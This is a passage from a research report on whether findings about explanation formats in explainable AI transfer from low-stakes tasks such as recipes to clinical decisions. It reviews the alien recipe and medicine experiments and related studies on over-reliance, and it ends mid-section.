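# Can design principles for machine-learning explanations carry over from recipes to clinical decisions?

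## What it means for an explanation design to carry over

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to their users. A machine-learning system learns from past data how to turn inputs, such as a patient's symptoms or a shopper's purchases, into an output, such as a diagnosis or a suggested product. The steps from input to output are often too complicated for anyone to follow. Designers therefore add an explanation, which is information that accompanies the output and gives some account of how or why the system produced it. This report uses that as a working definition because, as Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive".

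Testing explanations on people is slow, and it is slowest and most expensive with doctors. It would be convenient to test a design on a task where testing is cheap and then use it for clinical decisions. Suppose a cooking app explains its recipe suggestions with a list of if-then rules, and an experiment finds that home cooks check the suggestions faster when the list is shorter. Would a shorter list also help a doctor check a drug suggestion? Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, raised the possibility of general principles for designing explanations, like those that already guide user interface design. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) made the same suggestion in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*.

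Researchers still treat it as an open question whether an explanation design carries over. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a study of parole decisions by non-experts, and lists among its limitations that the benefits may not persist in other domains or with expert users.

An explanation's format is its type, length, order, wording and layout. Format is separate from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model did, so a short, tidy list of rules can still be wrong about the model. A domain is the subject matter of a decision, such as recipes, medicine or lending, together with its usual users and stakes. A task is what the person has to do with the explanation, such as predicting the system's output, checking it, or making the decision.

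In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) consider domain a poor guide to whether findings generalise, because one domain can include tasks as different as diagnosing cancer and annotating clinical notes. The boundary between food and medicine is also partly a convention. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) excluded systems that recommend food to people without a specific condition. By that criterion, the same dinner suggestion could count as healthcare for someone with diabetes but not for someone with no condition.

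### The main formats, on one dinner

A hypothetical app chooses between soup and salad based on the temperature, whether it is raining, the day of the week and what the diner ate yesterday. On a cold, dry Tuesday night, the app suggests soup to a diner who also had soup on Monday.

| Format | What the diner might see |
|---|---|
| Rules | Cold or raining → soup. Warm and dry → salad. |
| Feature attribution | Starting score 30. Cold: +40. Weekday: +10. Soup yesterday: −10. Final score 70; anything above 50 means soup. |
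| Counterfactual | Had the evening been warm, the app would have suggested salad. |
| Similar examples | Three other cold, dry weekday evenings on which the app suggested soup, with the diners' ratings: 5, 4 and 2 out of 5. |
| Free text | "It's a cold Tuesday, so a quick bowl of soup should suit you, even after yesterday's." |

The rules in the top row form a decision set, a list of independent if-then rules. A reader scans for the rule that applies and ignores the rest. Decision sets can also contain cognitive chunks, intermediate concepts that stand for a combination of inputs. A designer can make a chunk explicit by naming it, as in "cold or raining → gloomy" followed by "gloomy → soup", or leave it implicit by writing out "cold or raining" wherever the combination matters.

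Feature attribution measures how much each input raised or lowered the output. In the soup case, the contributions add up to the score (30 + 40 + 10 − 10 = 70). One common method, SHAP, calculates an input's contribution by averaging the difference it makes over every order in which the inputs could be added. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output, usually the smallest such change. It is useful to someone who wants a different result, but it leaves out most of the model's other behavior.

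Example-based explanations show similar past cases with their outcomes and leave the reader to find what those cases have in common. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe this as inductive reasoning. Rule-based explanations require deductive reasoning, in which the reader applies a general statement to the case at hand.

Unlike the other types of explanation, free text is defined more by its form than its content. A language model, a system trained to produce prose, can write a rule, a counterfactual or a list of reasons in the same friendly voice. Free text also makes lapses in faithfulness easy to miss. For example, the word "quick" in the table has no basis, because the app has no information about cooking times.

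Real screens tend to combine several kinds of information. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants saw a claim, the system's verdict and how certain the system was. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of the uncertainty, and a comparison group saw no explanation.

### What studies measure, and why the measures disagree

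Some tasks test only whether people have understood the system. In forward simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim define it, a person sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person has to work out what change to the input would produce a different output. In verification, which is simpler, the person sees the input, the explanation and the output and judges whether they fit together. These are proxy tasks when researchers use them in place of the decision people face in practice, such as a doctor's decision about what to prescribe.

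The usual outcomes are:

- response time, in seconds per case;
- accuracy at predicting the model;
- accuracy of the final decision;
- over-reliance, which is following the system's advice when it is wrong;
- satisfaction, normally a rating on a short scale.

An explanation that does well on some of the five measures may do poorly on others. Suppose a doctor has to choose between two drugs, and a system picks the right one in 80 cases out of 100. Explanation A is so clear that the doctor can predict the system's choice every time, and so persuasive that the doctor always accepts it. The doctor then makes 80 correct decisions and over-relies on the system in all 20 of its errors. Explanation B is slower to read and less pleasant, but with it the doctor overrules the system in 10 of its 20 errors and in 5 cases where it was right, and so makes 85 correct decisions. A would score higher in a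 study of speed, prediction or satisfaction, even though B leads to better prescriptions.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures the "behavioural value" of an explanation, which is the average difference in a person's accuracy with and without it. If the same doctor gets 82 cases right with the system's advice alone, explanation A has a behavioural value of −2 points and explanation B has a value of +3.

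Buçinca and colleagues give a reason to expect such splits outside invented examples. A person who has to predict the system's output must attend to the explanation, because there is nothing else to go on, but a person making a real decision has other things to think about and can skip it. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people limit the effort they put into thinking, even in medical diagnosis. Satisfaction is also a flawed measure. Lai and colleagues point out that people can feel they understand a model when they do not, and that trust is an attitude distinct from the behaviour of relying on the model. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence all affect whether someone follows advice, whatever they think of its source.

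A claim that an explanation design carries over is incomplete without a specified outcome. For example, shorter rules might speed up checking in every domain tested without improving decisions in any of them.

### Same direction, same ranking, same size

An explanation design carries over in the weakest useful sense if its effect has the same direction in each domain, so that whatever helps cooks also helps doctors by some amount. A stronger sense requires the ranking of formats to stay the same, so that the best format for recipes is also the best for drugs. The strongest sense requires the effect to be the same size.

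Take some invented results, in percentage points of correct decisions gained over showing no explanation.

| Format | Home cooks, recipes | Doctors, drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Short rules | +12 | +2 |
| Similar past cases | +8 | +5 |
| Feature attribution | +4 | +1 |

Every effect is positive, so the direction carries over for all the formats. The size does not, since short rules add twelve points in the recipe study but only two in the clinic. The ranking also changes. Past cases help doctors more than rules do, so a hospital that relied on the recipe study would pick the wrong format and gain three fewer points. If the doctors' figures had been +3, +2 and +1, the ranking would have carried over, even though each effect would have been a quarter of its size in the recipe study.

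The ranking of formats can also stay the same when their effect changes from helpful to harmful. If the doctors' figures were −1, −3 and −6, short rules would still rank first, but the hospital would do better to show no explanation at all. A ranking can show this only if it includes "no explanation" as an entry.

Which version matters depends on the use. Agreement in direction is enough for a rule of thumb such as "prefer fewer lines". For choosing between formats, the ranking must carry over, and for deciding whether a gain is worth ten extra seconds on every prescription, the size must too. Agreement in direction is also the easiest to get by luck, since two effects with random signs would agree half the time. In a small study, an effect that has shrunk to +2 can be impossible to tell from no effect.

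Whether an explanation design carries over is a separate question from whether a person's understanding does. *Transferable XAI* (2026) studies the latter, in users who have learned how one AI system behaves and then have to make sense of a related system in another domain. An explanation format could work equally well in two domains even if nobody ever used both systems.

### What changes when the domain changes

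If moving from recipes to drugs changed only the nouns, there would be little to investigate. Usually several other things move with them.

Prior knowledge is the most obvious difference between recipes and clinical decisions. Nearly everyone knows enough to reject an absurd recipe on sight, but a lay person cannot do the same with an absurd prescription. Knowledge also affects how people read an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a clinician who already groups autism and ADHD as developmental conditions, which other readers might have to learn first.

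Moving from recipes to clinical decisions also changes the users, who differ in more than whether they are experts or novices. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, separate expertise in the domain, in data analysis and in AI. A cardiologist may have plenty of domain expertise but none in data analysis or AI. Only 12 of the 41 papers they reviewed tested the domain experts the system was meant for. Many of the rest recruited online crowd workers, who have a financial reason to finish quickly.

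Choosing a recipe also carries less risk than making a clinical decision. Lai and colleagues warn that findings about reliance from low-risk settings may not hold in high-risk ones, and they cite an argument that researchers cannot properly study trust unless participants have something to lose.

The type of data matters because it determines what a person can check unaided. Ziadeh and Knoche contrast tables of numbers with data such as text and images. When a system circles a suspected tumour, a radiologist can look inside the circle and judge whether the system is right. A clinician can't check a risk score computed from a dozen blood values in the same way.

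Finally, tasks differ in whether they have a right answer. People can largely decide for themselves whether a recipe suits them, but whether a drug was the right one is a question of fact, though the answer may come late or never. Over-reliance means following *wrong* advice, so it can't be measured where everything is a matter of taste.

A moderator is a feature of the domain, task or user that changes the size or direction of an effect. A boundary condition is a stated limit outside which we should not expect a principle to hold, as in "Use short rules when the reader has under a minute." The right boundary need not match the division between domains. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that preventing medical errors at the bedside and moderating posts on social media may have similar needs because both involve a quick decision about a single case, while a scientist exploring a large biological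 dataset may have days.

When two domains differ in several moderators at once, comparing them cannot show which moderator caused a difference in results. Suppose shorter rules save lay people 20 seconds on low-stakes recipe checks and save doctors 8 seconds on high-stakes drug checks. The 12-second drop could come from the higher stakes, the doctors' expertise, or both. A designer therefore can't tell from this comparison how much time shorter rules would save patients checking their own prescriptions, who are lay people facing high stakes. The saving would be 8 seconds if the stakes explain the whole drop and 20 seconds if expertise does.

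Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) study this problem in general form in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*. External validity means whether a result holds outside the setting that produced it. Their main application concerns trials of small loans. To predict the effect in Bosnia from six other countries, they have at most five independent comparisons between countries but nine country-level terms that might matter, so at least four combinations of those terms stay undetermined. Recruiting more borrowers within each country would make each country's result more precise but would not add comparisons between countries.

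They propose stating an assumption and seeing how far it narrows the answer. In the prescription example, if the effects of stakes and expertise add up and neither shifts the saving by more than 10 seconds, the saving for patients must lie between 10 and 18 seconds. This range is usable, but it is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

The other option is to invent both domains and vary only the subject matter, as the 2018 and 2019 studies did with recipes and medicines for imaginary aliens. Lai and colleagues note that such artificial tasks let researchers control for confounding factors, but the results may not generalise to real applications.

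## The alien recipe and alien medicine experiments

In 2018 and 2019, a team from Harvard and Google published two rounds of experiments in which people read the same logical rules as either an alien's food preferences or an alien's treatment plan. Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people for the first round. Lage and colleagues, the same team with one addition, recruited another 900 for the second. All participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) is a shorter account of the second round that adds details about recruitment.

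### The same rules under two cover stories

Participants in the recipe version read that a machine-learning system had studied aliens and worked out what each liked to eat in various settings, such as on a weekend. In the medicine version, the system had worked out which drugs suited each alien's symptoms. Lage and colleagues meant the recipes to feel low-risk and the medicines high-risk, explaining that a mistake with a recipe would only be unpleasant, while a mistake with a medicine could be fatal.

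The rules below are invented examples. They are shorter than most in the studies but follow the same pattern. The two versions differ only in their words.

| Line | Recipe version | Medicine version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | weekend or snowing → restless | dizzy or hoarse → feverish |
| 2 | restless and laughing → fruit and grains | feverish and anxious → antibiotics and vitamins |
| 3 | humid and laughing → dairy and grains | bloated and anxious → stimulants and vitamins |
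| 4 | humid and sleepy → vegetables | bloated and itchy → laxatives |

Line 1 names a cognitive chunk, "restless". Without the name, line 2 would start with "(weekend or snowing) and laughing".

The researchers chose aliens so that participants would have no prior knowledge of what the subjects ate or which drugs cured them. With human patients, a participant who knew some medicine could answer without reading the rules. Each question introduced a new alien so that participants could not reuse what they had learned about the last one. A dictionary on the screen listed which foods were grains and which drugs were antibiotics. The researchers gave each invented drug a name that began with the same letter as its class (Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin were antibiotics) to make the drugs as easy to classify as bagels and rice.

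Prior knowledge was a reasonable concern. In a pilot study for *Visualizing Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) used rules from real diabetes data and found that participants could guess the answers by intuition, with little attention to the rules. The researchers had to rename the inputs after minerals and invent a disease. Removing prior knowledge gave the alien studies a clean comparison between two domains, but it also made those domains less different than real recipes and real medicine are.

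### One set of rules, three tasks

Suppose it is snowing and the alien is laughing.

In the simulation task, the participant picks a meal to satisfy the alien. Snow makes this alien restless (line 1), and when it is restless and laughing, it wants fruit and grains (line 2). The dictionary lists apples as fruit and rice as a grain, so apples and rice would be a correct answer.

In the verification task, the screen shows a recommended meal, say milk and rice, and the participant judges whether it would satisfy the alien. The reasoning is the same until the last step, when the participant compares the meal with what the alien wants. Milk is dairy and the alien wants fruit, so the answer is no.

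In the counterfactual task, the participant sees the same recommendation and has to say whether the alien's satisfaction with the milk and rice would change if it were humid instead of snowing. Line 3 would then apply and the alien would want dairy and grains, so the meal that failed before would succeed. The answer is yes, but the participant has to work through the rules twice to reach it.

A participant in the medicine version would take the same steps for a hoarse, anxious alien. Narayanan and colleagues used only verification, which they considered the simplest of these tasks. Lage and colleagues used all three.

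### What slowed people down

Each participant saw one cover story and one kind of complexity. Some saw rule sets of different sizes, from 2 to 10 lines, with either 2 or 5 terms in the output half of each rule. Others saw between 1 and 5 cognitive chunks, named or unnamed. The rest saw rule sets in which the relevant inputs appeared more or less often, which changed how many lines they had to check. The researchers told everyone to put accuracy first and speed second.

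They then used regression to estimate the average number of seconds each change added to the time taken to answer correctly. The years in the table are publication years.

| Change to the explanation | 2018 recipes | 2018 medicines | 2019 recipes | 2019 medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.77 | +3.30 | +1.01 | +1.17 |
| One more output term | +1.34 | +1.68 | +1.57 | +2.35 |
| One more chunk | +8.44 | +4.60 | +5.88 | +6.04 |
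| Chunks unnamed instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.93 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the inputs | +2.40 | +2.13 | +0.88 | +1.90 |

New concepts slowed participants more than extra lines did. In 2019, going from 1 chunk to 5 added about 24 seconds in either domain, while going from 2 lines to 10 added 8 or 9. Repeated terms had no statistically significant effect on time in 2019. Designers of decision sets had put effort into keeping rules from overlapping, which limits repetition. Lage and colleagues suggested that designers should worry more about length and about how they introduce new concepts.

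The ranking of these delays depends on whether they are measured per step or over the full range tested. Each additional chunk added more time than each additional line in both rounds and both domains. Over the full range tested in the 2018 study, however, chunks added more time than lines for recipes (34 seconds against 30) but less for medicines (18 against 26). Chance could easily account for that reversal, but a designer deciding whether to cut chunks or lines would want to know how many of each could be cut.

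The burden of each extra line also fell by about two-thirds from the first round to the second, in both domains. The second round used different rule sets, averaged results over three tasks instead of one, and excluded more people. Whatever the reason, changing the experiment's design affected this burden far more than switching from recipes to medicine.

### Why naming a concept made it slower

People were faster in both rounds and both domains when the chunk had no name and they had to read the long condition. Both teams had expected names to help, because a name lets the reader hold one idea in place of the condition, and psychologists have long argued that grouping items this way eases the load on working memory.

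Naming chunks may slow people down because each named chunk adds a line, which takes time. Participants in these experiments saw 3 chunks on average, so naming them added about 3 lines. At the 2018 rates, 3 lines would add 11 seconds for recipes and 10 for medicines, which is most of the observed penalty of 15 and 12 seconds. At the 2019 rates, they would account for only 3 or 4 seconds out of 8 and 13. This is a rough calculation, because it uses the time per line from a different group of participants.

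Lage and colleagues suggested that readers may prefer working out the answer from one long line to jumping between two short ones, or that definitions make the rules harder to scan. They wondered whether highlighting the relevant inputs would remove the effect. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) proposes that fluency, the ease with which people process information, could explain the findings on chunks.

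The experiments may also have understated the value of naming concepts, because every name was new to the reader and each named chunk appeared only twice in a rule set before the next alien brought new rules. A cardiologist already knows what "heart failure" means and would probably not want it replaced with a list of signs. Lage and colleagues called for follow-up studies with more familiar concepts and with chunks that recur more often. Until someone runs them, the advice to leave new concepts unnamed is supported only for unfamiliar names used briefly, and there is no reason to extend it to the established vocabulary of medicine or cooking.

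### Accuracy and layout

None of the changes to the explanation had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in the 2019 experiments. In the 2018 experiments, two did, both in the medicine version. Longer explanations lowered accuracy and, oddly, more chunks raised it. Narayanan and colleagues speculated that some kinds of complexity make people think more slowly and carefully.

The instructions probably explain much of this, because people who have unlimited time and are told to be accurate will spend extra seconds on a hard question rather than get it wrong. The screening had also removed people who made mistakes during practice. Accuracy was much lower in pilot studies with a time limit, because participants guessed as time ran out rather than leave a question unanswered. Lage and colleagues expected that, under a time limit, the effects they found on speed would appear as effects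 on accuracy instead.

The researchers also used the pilots to test the layout. They moved the blocks of text around the screen, changed the colours, tried the rules as paragraphs, and reversed their order from "if A, then B" to "B if A". All of these changes affected response time and accuracy, although the researchers published no figures. They kept the arrangement with the best accuracy and satisfaction and used it for both domains. The main experiments therefore did not test whether the best layout for recipes is also the best for medicines.

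Layout can greatly affect how quickly people use a set of rules. Yuan and colleagues showed about 300 people a set of 18 rules, either as ordinary text or with each input in its own column. With text, people took more than 40 seconds to work out the most common prediction for a given type of patient. Columns cut that by about 18 seconds and left accuracy almost unchanged. Columns saved about 7 seconds when people had to work backwards from a prediction to the typical patient. This experiment used different rules and questions from the alien experiments, so the results are only loosely comparable, but the 18 seconds saved is about three times the time each chunk added in the 2019 study.

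### What the 19 matching effects were about

Lage and colleagues argued for general principles on the grounds that 19 of the 21 effects that were statistically significant in at least one domain had the same sign in both. For these 19, the 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of values compatible with the data) lay entirely on the same side of zero in both domains. The other two effects were unclear in one domain, and none reversed sign.

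The researchers ran 66 tests and, to allow for so many, required a p-value below about 0.0008. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect.) Applying that threshold to the published table reproduces the 21 significant effects. Thirteen of them concern the type of task, such as the finding that counterfactual questions take longer than simulation questions, and only eight concern the explanation.

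All eight have the same sign in both domains, so the claim holds. But the eight cover only four properties (the number of lines, output terms and chunks, and whether the chunks had names), each counted once for response time and once for rated difficulty. Both outcomes come from the same people answering the same questions, and they may not be independent, since Lage and colleagues pointed out that Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour when they finish faster, which could make quick questions feel easier.

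The match on all four properties is still good evidence that these effects have the same direction in both domains. If a property had no effect in the second domain, its confidence interval would fall entirely on the matching side of zero only about one time in forty, so chance is not a plausible explanation for all four matches.

A quirk shared by the recipe and medicine rule sets could produce similar results in both domains. The researchers wrote one rule set by hand for each combination of settings and used the same logical structure in both domains. If the rule set with five chunks happened to be awkward for a reason unrelated to chunks, such as the position of the key line, it would have been equally awkward as a recipe and as a prescription. Using several different rule sets for each setting would have separated the effects of such quirks from the effects of the settings.

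In four places, the text of the 2019 papers attributes a result to one domain while the table shows it in the other. For example, the text says the number of lines had a significant effect on time only for recipes, but the table shows a significant effect only for medicines. The table is probably right. Estimates from fewer participants should be less precise, and in all three 2019 experiments, the column with the less precise estimates is for the domain that had fewer participants by the researchers' counts. The mix-up does not affect the 19 out of 21, because two matching results still match if their labels are swapped.

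### Did the effects have the same size?

Matching signs show only that the direction of an effect carries over. Comparing the effect's size across domains requires an interaction test, which checks whether the difference between the domains is larger than chance would explain. Neither round included one. An approximate version can be calculated from the published figures, but the researchers did not make or endorse that calculation.

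The largest gap in the 2018 response times is for chunks, which cost 8.44 seconds each for recipes and 4.60 for medicines. The p-values show how far each estimate lies from zero in units of its standard error, the typical size of its chance error. For recipes the distance is about 8.6 standard errors, so one standard error is 8.44 / 8.6 = 0.98 seconds. For medicines it is 4.60 / 4.3 = 1.07 seconds. The standard error of the gap is then

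√(0.98² + 1.07²) ≈ 1.45 seconds.

The two slowdowns differ by 3.84 seconds, or about 2.6 standard errors (p ≈ 0.008). Taken alone, this would suggest that a new concept slowed people nearly twice as much when the rules were about food as when they were about medicine.

In the 2019 results, the gap nearly disappeared. A chunk added 5.88 seconds for recipes and 6.04 for medicines, and the same calculation gives a plausible range for the difference of about 2 seconds in either direction. The average of the two rounds, with more weight on the more precise one, is a gap of 1.4 seconds, with a range from slightly below zero to just over 3. The domains may differ, but the evidence for a difference is weak.

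In 2018, each extra chunk lowered people's rating of the explanation by 0.21 points out of 10 for recipes and by 0.02 for medicines, though the medicine effect was indistinguishable from zero. In 2019, each extra chunk raised the rated difficulty by 0.25 points on a five-point scale for recipes and by 0.18 for medicines. The p-values for the differences between recipes and medicines are about 0.01 for 2018 and 0.001 for 2019. If the table's labels are correct, extra chunks worsened ratings more for recipes in both years, even in the year when they added the same number of seconds for recipes and medicines.

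The two rounds give 30 such comparisons, from five properties of the explanation and three outcomes in each round. Four have p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce one or two. Three of the four involve the number of chunks, and the other is the effect of output terms on the 2018 ratings. Some of the remaining pairs are very close. In 2019, for example, an extra line raised the rated difficulty by 0.050 points in one domain and 0.049 in the other. So most of the effects could be the same size in both domains, and the effect of chunks is the most likely exception.

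All these p-values are probably too small. In the 2019 round, each person answered a dozen or more questions, and the analysis treated every answer as a separate observation. The researchers subtracted each person's average time, which removes differences in overall reading speed but not differences in how much chunks slow each person down. If allowing for that made the standard errors 50% larger, the p-value for the 2018 gap in response times would rise from 0.008 to about 0.08. The chunks' effect on time within each domain would remain clear.

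### Did the tasks agree as well?

Lage and colleagues also reported that the same kinds of complexity mattered in all three tasks. They suggested that researchers could therefore save money by running only the simplest task, or even by asking people how hard an explanation was to use. People were generally fastest at simulation and slowest and least accurate at counterfactual reasoning, which fits the number of steps each task requires.

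That suggestion goes further than the analysis supports. The regressions allowed each task to have its own average time, but they estimated a single increase in time per line or per chunk for all three tasks. The claim that the increases were similar across tasks is based on how the graphs look.

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) later qualified this finding. The study compared eighteen conditions with simulated users, then tested the most promising differences on people. The best explanation depended on the task. People were best at detecting whether a model used a forbidden input when the explanations followed the model closely. For counterfactual simulation, explanations that stayed stable across similar inputs worked better. For forward simulation, simple explanations and close-fitting ones worked equally well until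 the researchers added time pressure, after which the simple ones worked better.

The two sets of results are compatible. Adding lines to a decision set may slow people down on every task, even if a different kind of explanation would suit some tasks better. The alien studies compared decision sets only with other decision sets, so they could test whether complexity slows people down across tasks, but not whether one format is best for all of them.

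### What the aliens leave out

The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble the output of a machine-learning system, and they defined the correct answer as whatever the rules implied, so the rules were always right. Participants could never discover that a rule misdescribed the model or that the system had recommended a harmful drug, so they had no opportunity to over-rely on bad advice. Lage and colleagues wrote that future work must connect these basic tasks to real ones, such as finding a model's errors or deciding whether to trust it.

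The experiments used aliens so that no participant would have relevant expertise, but this means the "clinical" participants were lay people solving logic puzzles with medical words in them. Most participants were from the US or Canada and under 50, and the majority had a bachelor's degree.

The participants were also unusually good at logic puzzles. The 2019 analysis included only people who answered all three practice questions correctly, either on the first set or on a second set given to those who failed. Only 367 of the 900 recruits (41%) passed both this test and a check for distraction. In 2018, when participants practised only verification, 452 of the 600 remained. Lage and colleagues defended the filter by arguing that real users would have training, which a short online study could not provide. This is a fair defence of the results on speed, but it is less helpful for the comparison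 between domains, because people who can reduce a puzzle to its logic are the least likely to care whether it is about food or drugs.

The researchers tested recipes and medicines in separate experiments. They posted the six second-round experiments one after another between July and December 2018, so they did not randomly assign participants to recipes or medicines. The groups were similar in age, education, gender and nationality. Still, in a footnote to the conference paper, the researchers justify recruiting this way on the grounds that they made no direct comparisons between experiments. Claiming that the results are consistent across domains requires such a comparison, even if only of the direction of the effects.

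It is also unclear whether the medicine version felt riskier to participants. The researchers measured time, accuracy and ease of use, but did not report asking how serious the decision seemed. Narayanan and colleagues thought satisfaction looked lower in the medicine version and wondered if people felt more agitated about doing badly there. But they had centred the ratings in their graph on each person's own average, which should have removed any overall difference between the groups.

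A later experiment shows that stakes can change behaviour even when the patients are imaginary. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose cartoonish block creatures with the help of an AI system that was sometimes wrong. One group was told the disease was mild and could earn a £1.50 bonus for accuracy. The other was told it was life-threatening, saw a warning on the screen, and could earn £4.50. The second group took longer over each diagnosis and followed the system's wrong advice more often.

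Johnson's study was small, and it changed the money and the story together, so the story alone may have little effect. It also tested AI recommendations without explanations. It is relevant because stakes affected over-reliance, which the alien studies did not measure. Both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5, so simply asking people how much the decision mattered would not have revealed the difference.

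The strongest reason to take the agreement between recipes and medicines seriously is that the researchers looked for a difference under conditions that should have made one easy to attribute to the domain. They held the logic constant and could have found that chunks slowed people down for food but sped them up for drugs. That result would have badly weakened the hope for general principles, but they didn't find it.

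A reversal was never very likely, though. The words changed, but the reader, the rules, the screen and the reward stayed the same, and an extra line presumably takes time to read whether or not it mentions antibiotics. The result supports the modest principle that lay people following unfamiliar rules take longer when there are more lines and more new concepts, whatever the rules are about. It gives much less support to the idea that a format which helps people choose dinner will help doctors prescribe. The researchers' wording wavers between the two claims. The abstract of the conference paper suggests that common design principles "may exist", while its conclusion suggests that they do.

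### What later studies did with the task

No later study seems to have repeated both cover stories. The team's subsequent work kept the medicines and dropped the recipes.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) made the puzzle more like a decision with advice. Participants played doctors on a 20-minute shift and prescribed one drug per alien. Every treatment plan included intermediate symptoms, which are named chunks in the earlier terminology. The AI system recommended a drug and gave one of these symptoms as its reason. For instance, it might recommend tranquilizers because the alien has low blood pressure. Unlike the rules of 2018 and 2019, the advice could be wrong. The system recommended the best drug 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

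In an experiment with 316 people, Swaroop and colleagues varied whether the advice appeared before or after the participant's own first answer, and whether a timer was on the screen. Without a timer, the order made no clear difference to accuracy, speed or over-reliance. With a timer, people who saw the advice first answered faster and over-relied on it more, but were about as accurate. Even with the same subject matter throughout, a designer who tested the two orders only without a timer would have missed these differences.

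People also differed in how much they over-relied on the AI's advice. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) gave deliberately wrong advice on two early questions and could then predict, with more than 90% accuracy, who would over-rely for the rest of the session. Adapting the timing and amount of advice to the person made the answers of those who over-relied more accurate, while the others did about equally well with every version.

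## Experiments that use the same explanations in several real tasks

With real data, researchers can apply the same explanation method to two datasets and compare the results. They can't keep an explanation word for word and change only its subject, as the alien experiments did, because a rule about a loan applicant's income, for example, has no counterpart in a picture of a handwritten digit. Comparisons across datasets are uncommon. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) lists earlier studies, most of which used only one task, such as detecting fraud or estimating the price of an apartment.

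As with the alien experiments, showing that an effect differs between tasks requires an interaction test. A significant effect in one task but not in the other is not enough, because two equal effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold by chance.

### Defendants, forests and incomes

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) chose two questions that the public feels unequally informed about: whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and whether the main tree species in an area is spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending.

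In the main experiments, 782 people made predictions about defendants and 561 made predictions about forests. For each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. One group saw no explanation. The others each saw one of four formats: feature importance (how much the model relies on each input in general), feature attribution, similar past cases, or a counterfactual. Wang and Yin wanted explanations to help people understand the model, recognize when its predictions were uncertain, and trust its correct predictions but not its wrong ones.

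Wang and Yin concluded that the explanations' effectiveness differed greatly between the two tasks, and they linked this to how much people knew about each subject. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, likewise describe earlier findings that explanations may improve none of the three on unfamiliar tasks. If that is right, even the direction of an effect may not carry over between tasks, because a benefit can disappear when the subject is unfamiliar. Wang and Yin published an extended version of their study as *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022).

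Familiarity depends on the user as well as the subject. If Wang and Yin are right, an explanation format that helps home cooks might help pharmacists more than it helps patients checking their own prescriptions.

But their experiments can't establish that familiarity was the cause, because reoffending and forest cover also differ in their inputs, in how serious a mistake seems and in how strongly people feel about the subject. The 83% said they felt better informed, which is a weak guide to whether they could predict who would reoffend.

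In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) also had people predict reoffending, and had others predict whether someone had a high income. They divided 300 people into six groups of 50, three for each task. In each task, one group worked without the AI system, one saw its prediction, and one saw the prediction with an "anchor", an if-then rule listing facts that are enough to fix the prediction whatever the other facts are. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

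In the income task, people did better with the prediction, with or without the rule, than they did alone. Adding the rule to the prediction made no significant difference (p = 0.28). In the reoffending task, neither the prediction nor the rule made a detectable difference.

The researchers' interaction test was clearly significant (p < 0.001), but it covered all three conditions, and the tasks differed mainly in how useful the *prediction* was. The income model was right about 84% of the time, while the reoffending model was right 69% of the time, not much better than the 64% that people managed alone. Anyone who compared only "no help" with "AI plus explanation" could have mistaken a difference in the models' accuracy for a difference in how well rules work in each domain.

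The effect of the explanation itself was indistinguishable from zero in both domains, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that it was the same in both. If scores in every group varied as much as those of the people who judged reoffending alone, the margin of error on a comparison between two groups would be nearly 4 percentage points in either direction. The rules could therefore have helped by 3 points in one domain and hurt by 3 in the other without the experiment detecting either effect.

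Alufaisan and colleagues designed the study partly to make sense of earlier results. In two papers, explanations improved decisions, and both used material people can inspect for themselves: pictures of food and the text of hotel reviews. Papers that found no benefit used tables of variables, but their participants also gave different kinds of answers, such as a number on a scale. Alufaisan and colleagues combined tables with a simple two-way choice and again found no clear benefit. This suggests that the type of data matters more than the type of answer, although one experiment with wide margins of error isn't enough to establish that.

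### Agreement carried over better than accuracy

In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) asked 659 people to identify a handwritten digit in an image and 665 people to judge from its text whether an online review was good, average or bad. Each person classified one item with the help of an AI prediction, which was wrong in half of the selected cases.

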